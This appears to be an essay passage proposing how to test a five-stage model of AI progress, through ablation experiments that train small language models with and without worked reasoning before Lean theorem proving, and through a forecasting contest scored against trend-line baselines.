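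### A study that could decide the matter

The five-stage model puts reasoning in ordinary language before formal proof, and a good test would start with that dependence. Researchers could train several versions of a small language model from scratch, using the same design, amount of text and computing power for each, and measure how well each version learns to prove theorems in Lean. They would train each version several times, in case the random starting point affects the result.

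| Version | Training text | What the five-stage model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Ordinary text, worked reasoning and Lean proofs | Learns formal proof |
| No worked reasoning | More ordinary text in place of the worked reasoning | Fails at formal proof, or learns it much later |
| Control | More ordinary text in place of other, equally useful text | Does nearly as well as the complete version |
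| Reversed | Lean proofs first, worked reasoning afterwards | Makes little progress on proofs until the worked reasoning arrives |

The control is essential because removing any useful text could make a model somewhat worse at everything. The researchers should also train another version without the Lean proofs and check that it can still reason in words. If each ability declined equally without the other, the two would support each other and neither would have to come first. The researchers should record the probability the model gives each correct step as well as the number of theorems it proves, because counting only proved theorems could make gradual improvement look like a jump.

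The hardest part would be deciding what counts as worked reasoning. Recipes, legal judgments and detective stories all contain it, and a Lean proof is a series of steps. Supporters and critics would have to agree on the definition before training began, or the losing side could object that the researchers had removed the wrong text.

An experiment on small models can't show that the whole field moves in stages, so the study would also need a forecasting contest. On a fixed date, people who think AI develops in stages would name the next boundary between stages, say which measurements should change there and in what direction, and give probabilities for scores over the next two or three years. The measurements should come from several developers and include tasks that a computer can't easily mark.

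The judges would compare their forecasts with three others: a straight line through past results, a curve based on spending on computing power, data and research, and the forecast of a program that adds a bend whenever the latest results justify one but isn't given the names of the stages. If the best model's horizon turned out to be 64 hours, a forecast of 32 or 128 hours would be wrong by one doubling. The judges would also penalise overconfidence.

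A stage model would have to beat the third rival, because a program that only detects bends can already adapt to changes of speed. Beating it would show that the supporters knew something about when or where the next bend would come. Even then, if the version without worked reasoning learned formal proof about as well as the control, the supporters would have found useful boundaries between stages but would not have shown that the later stage depends on the earlier one, as their order requires.
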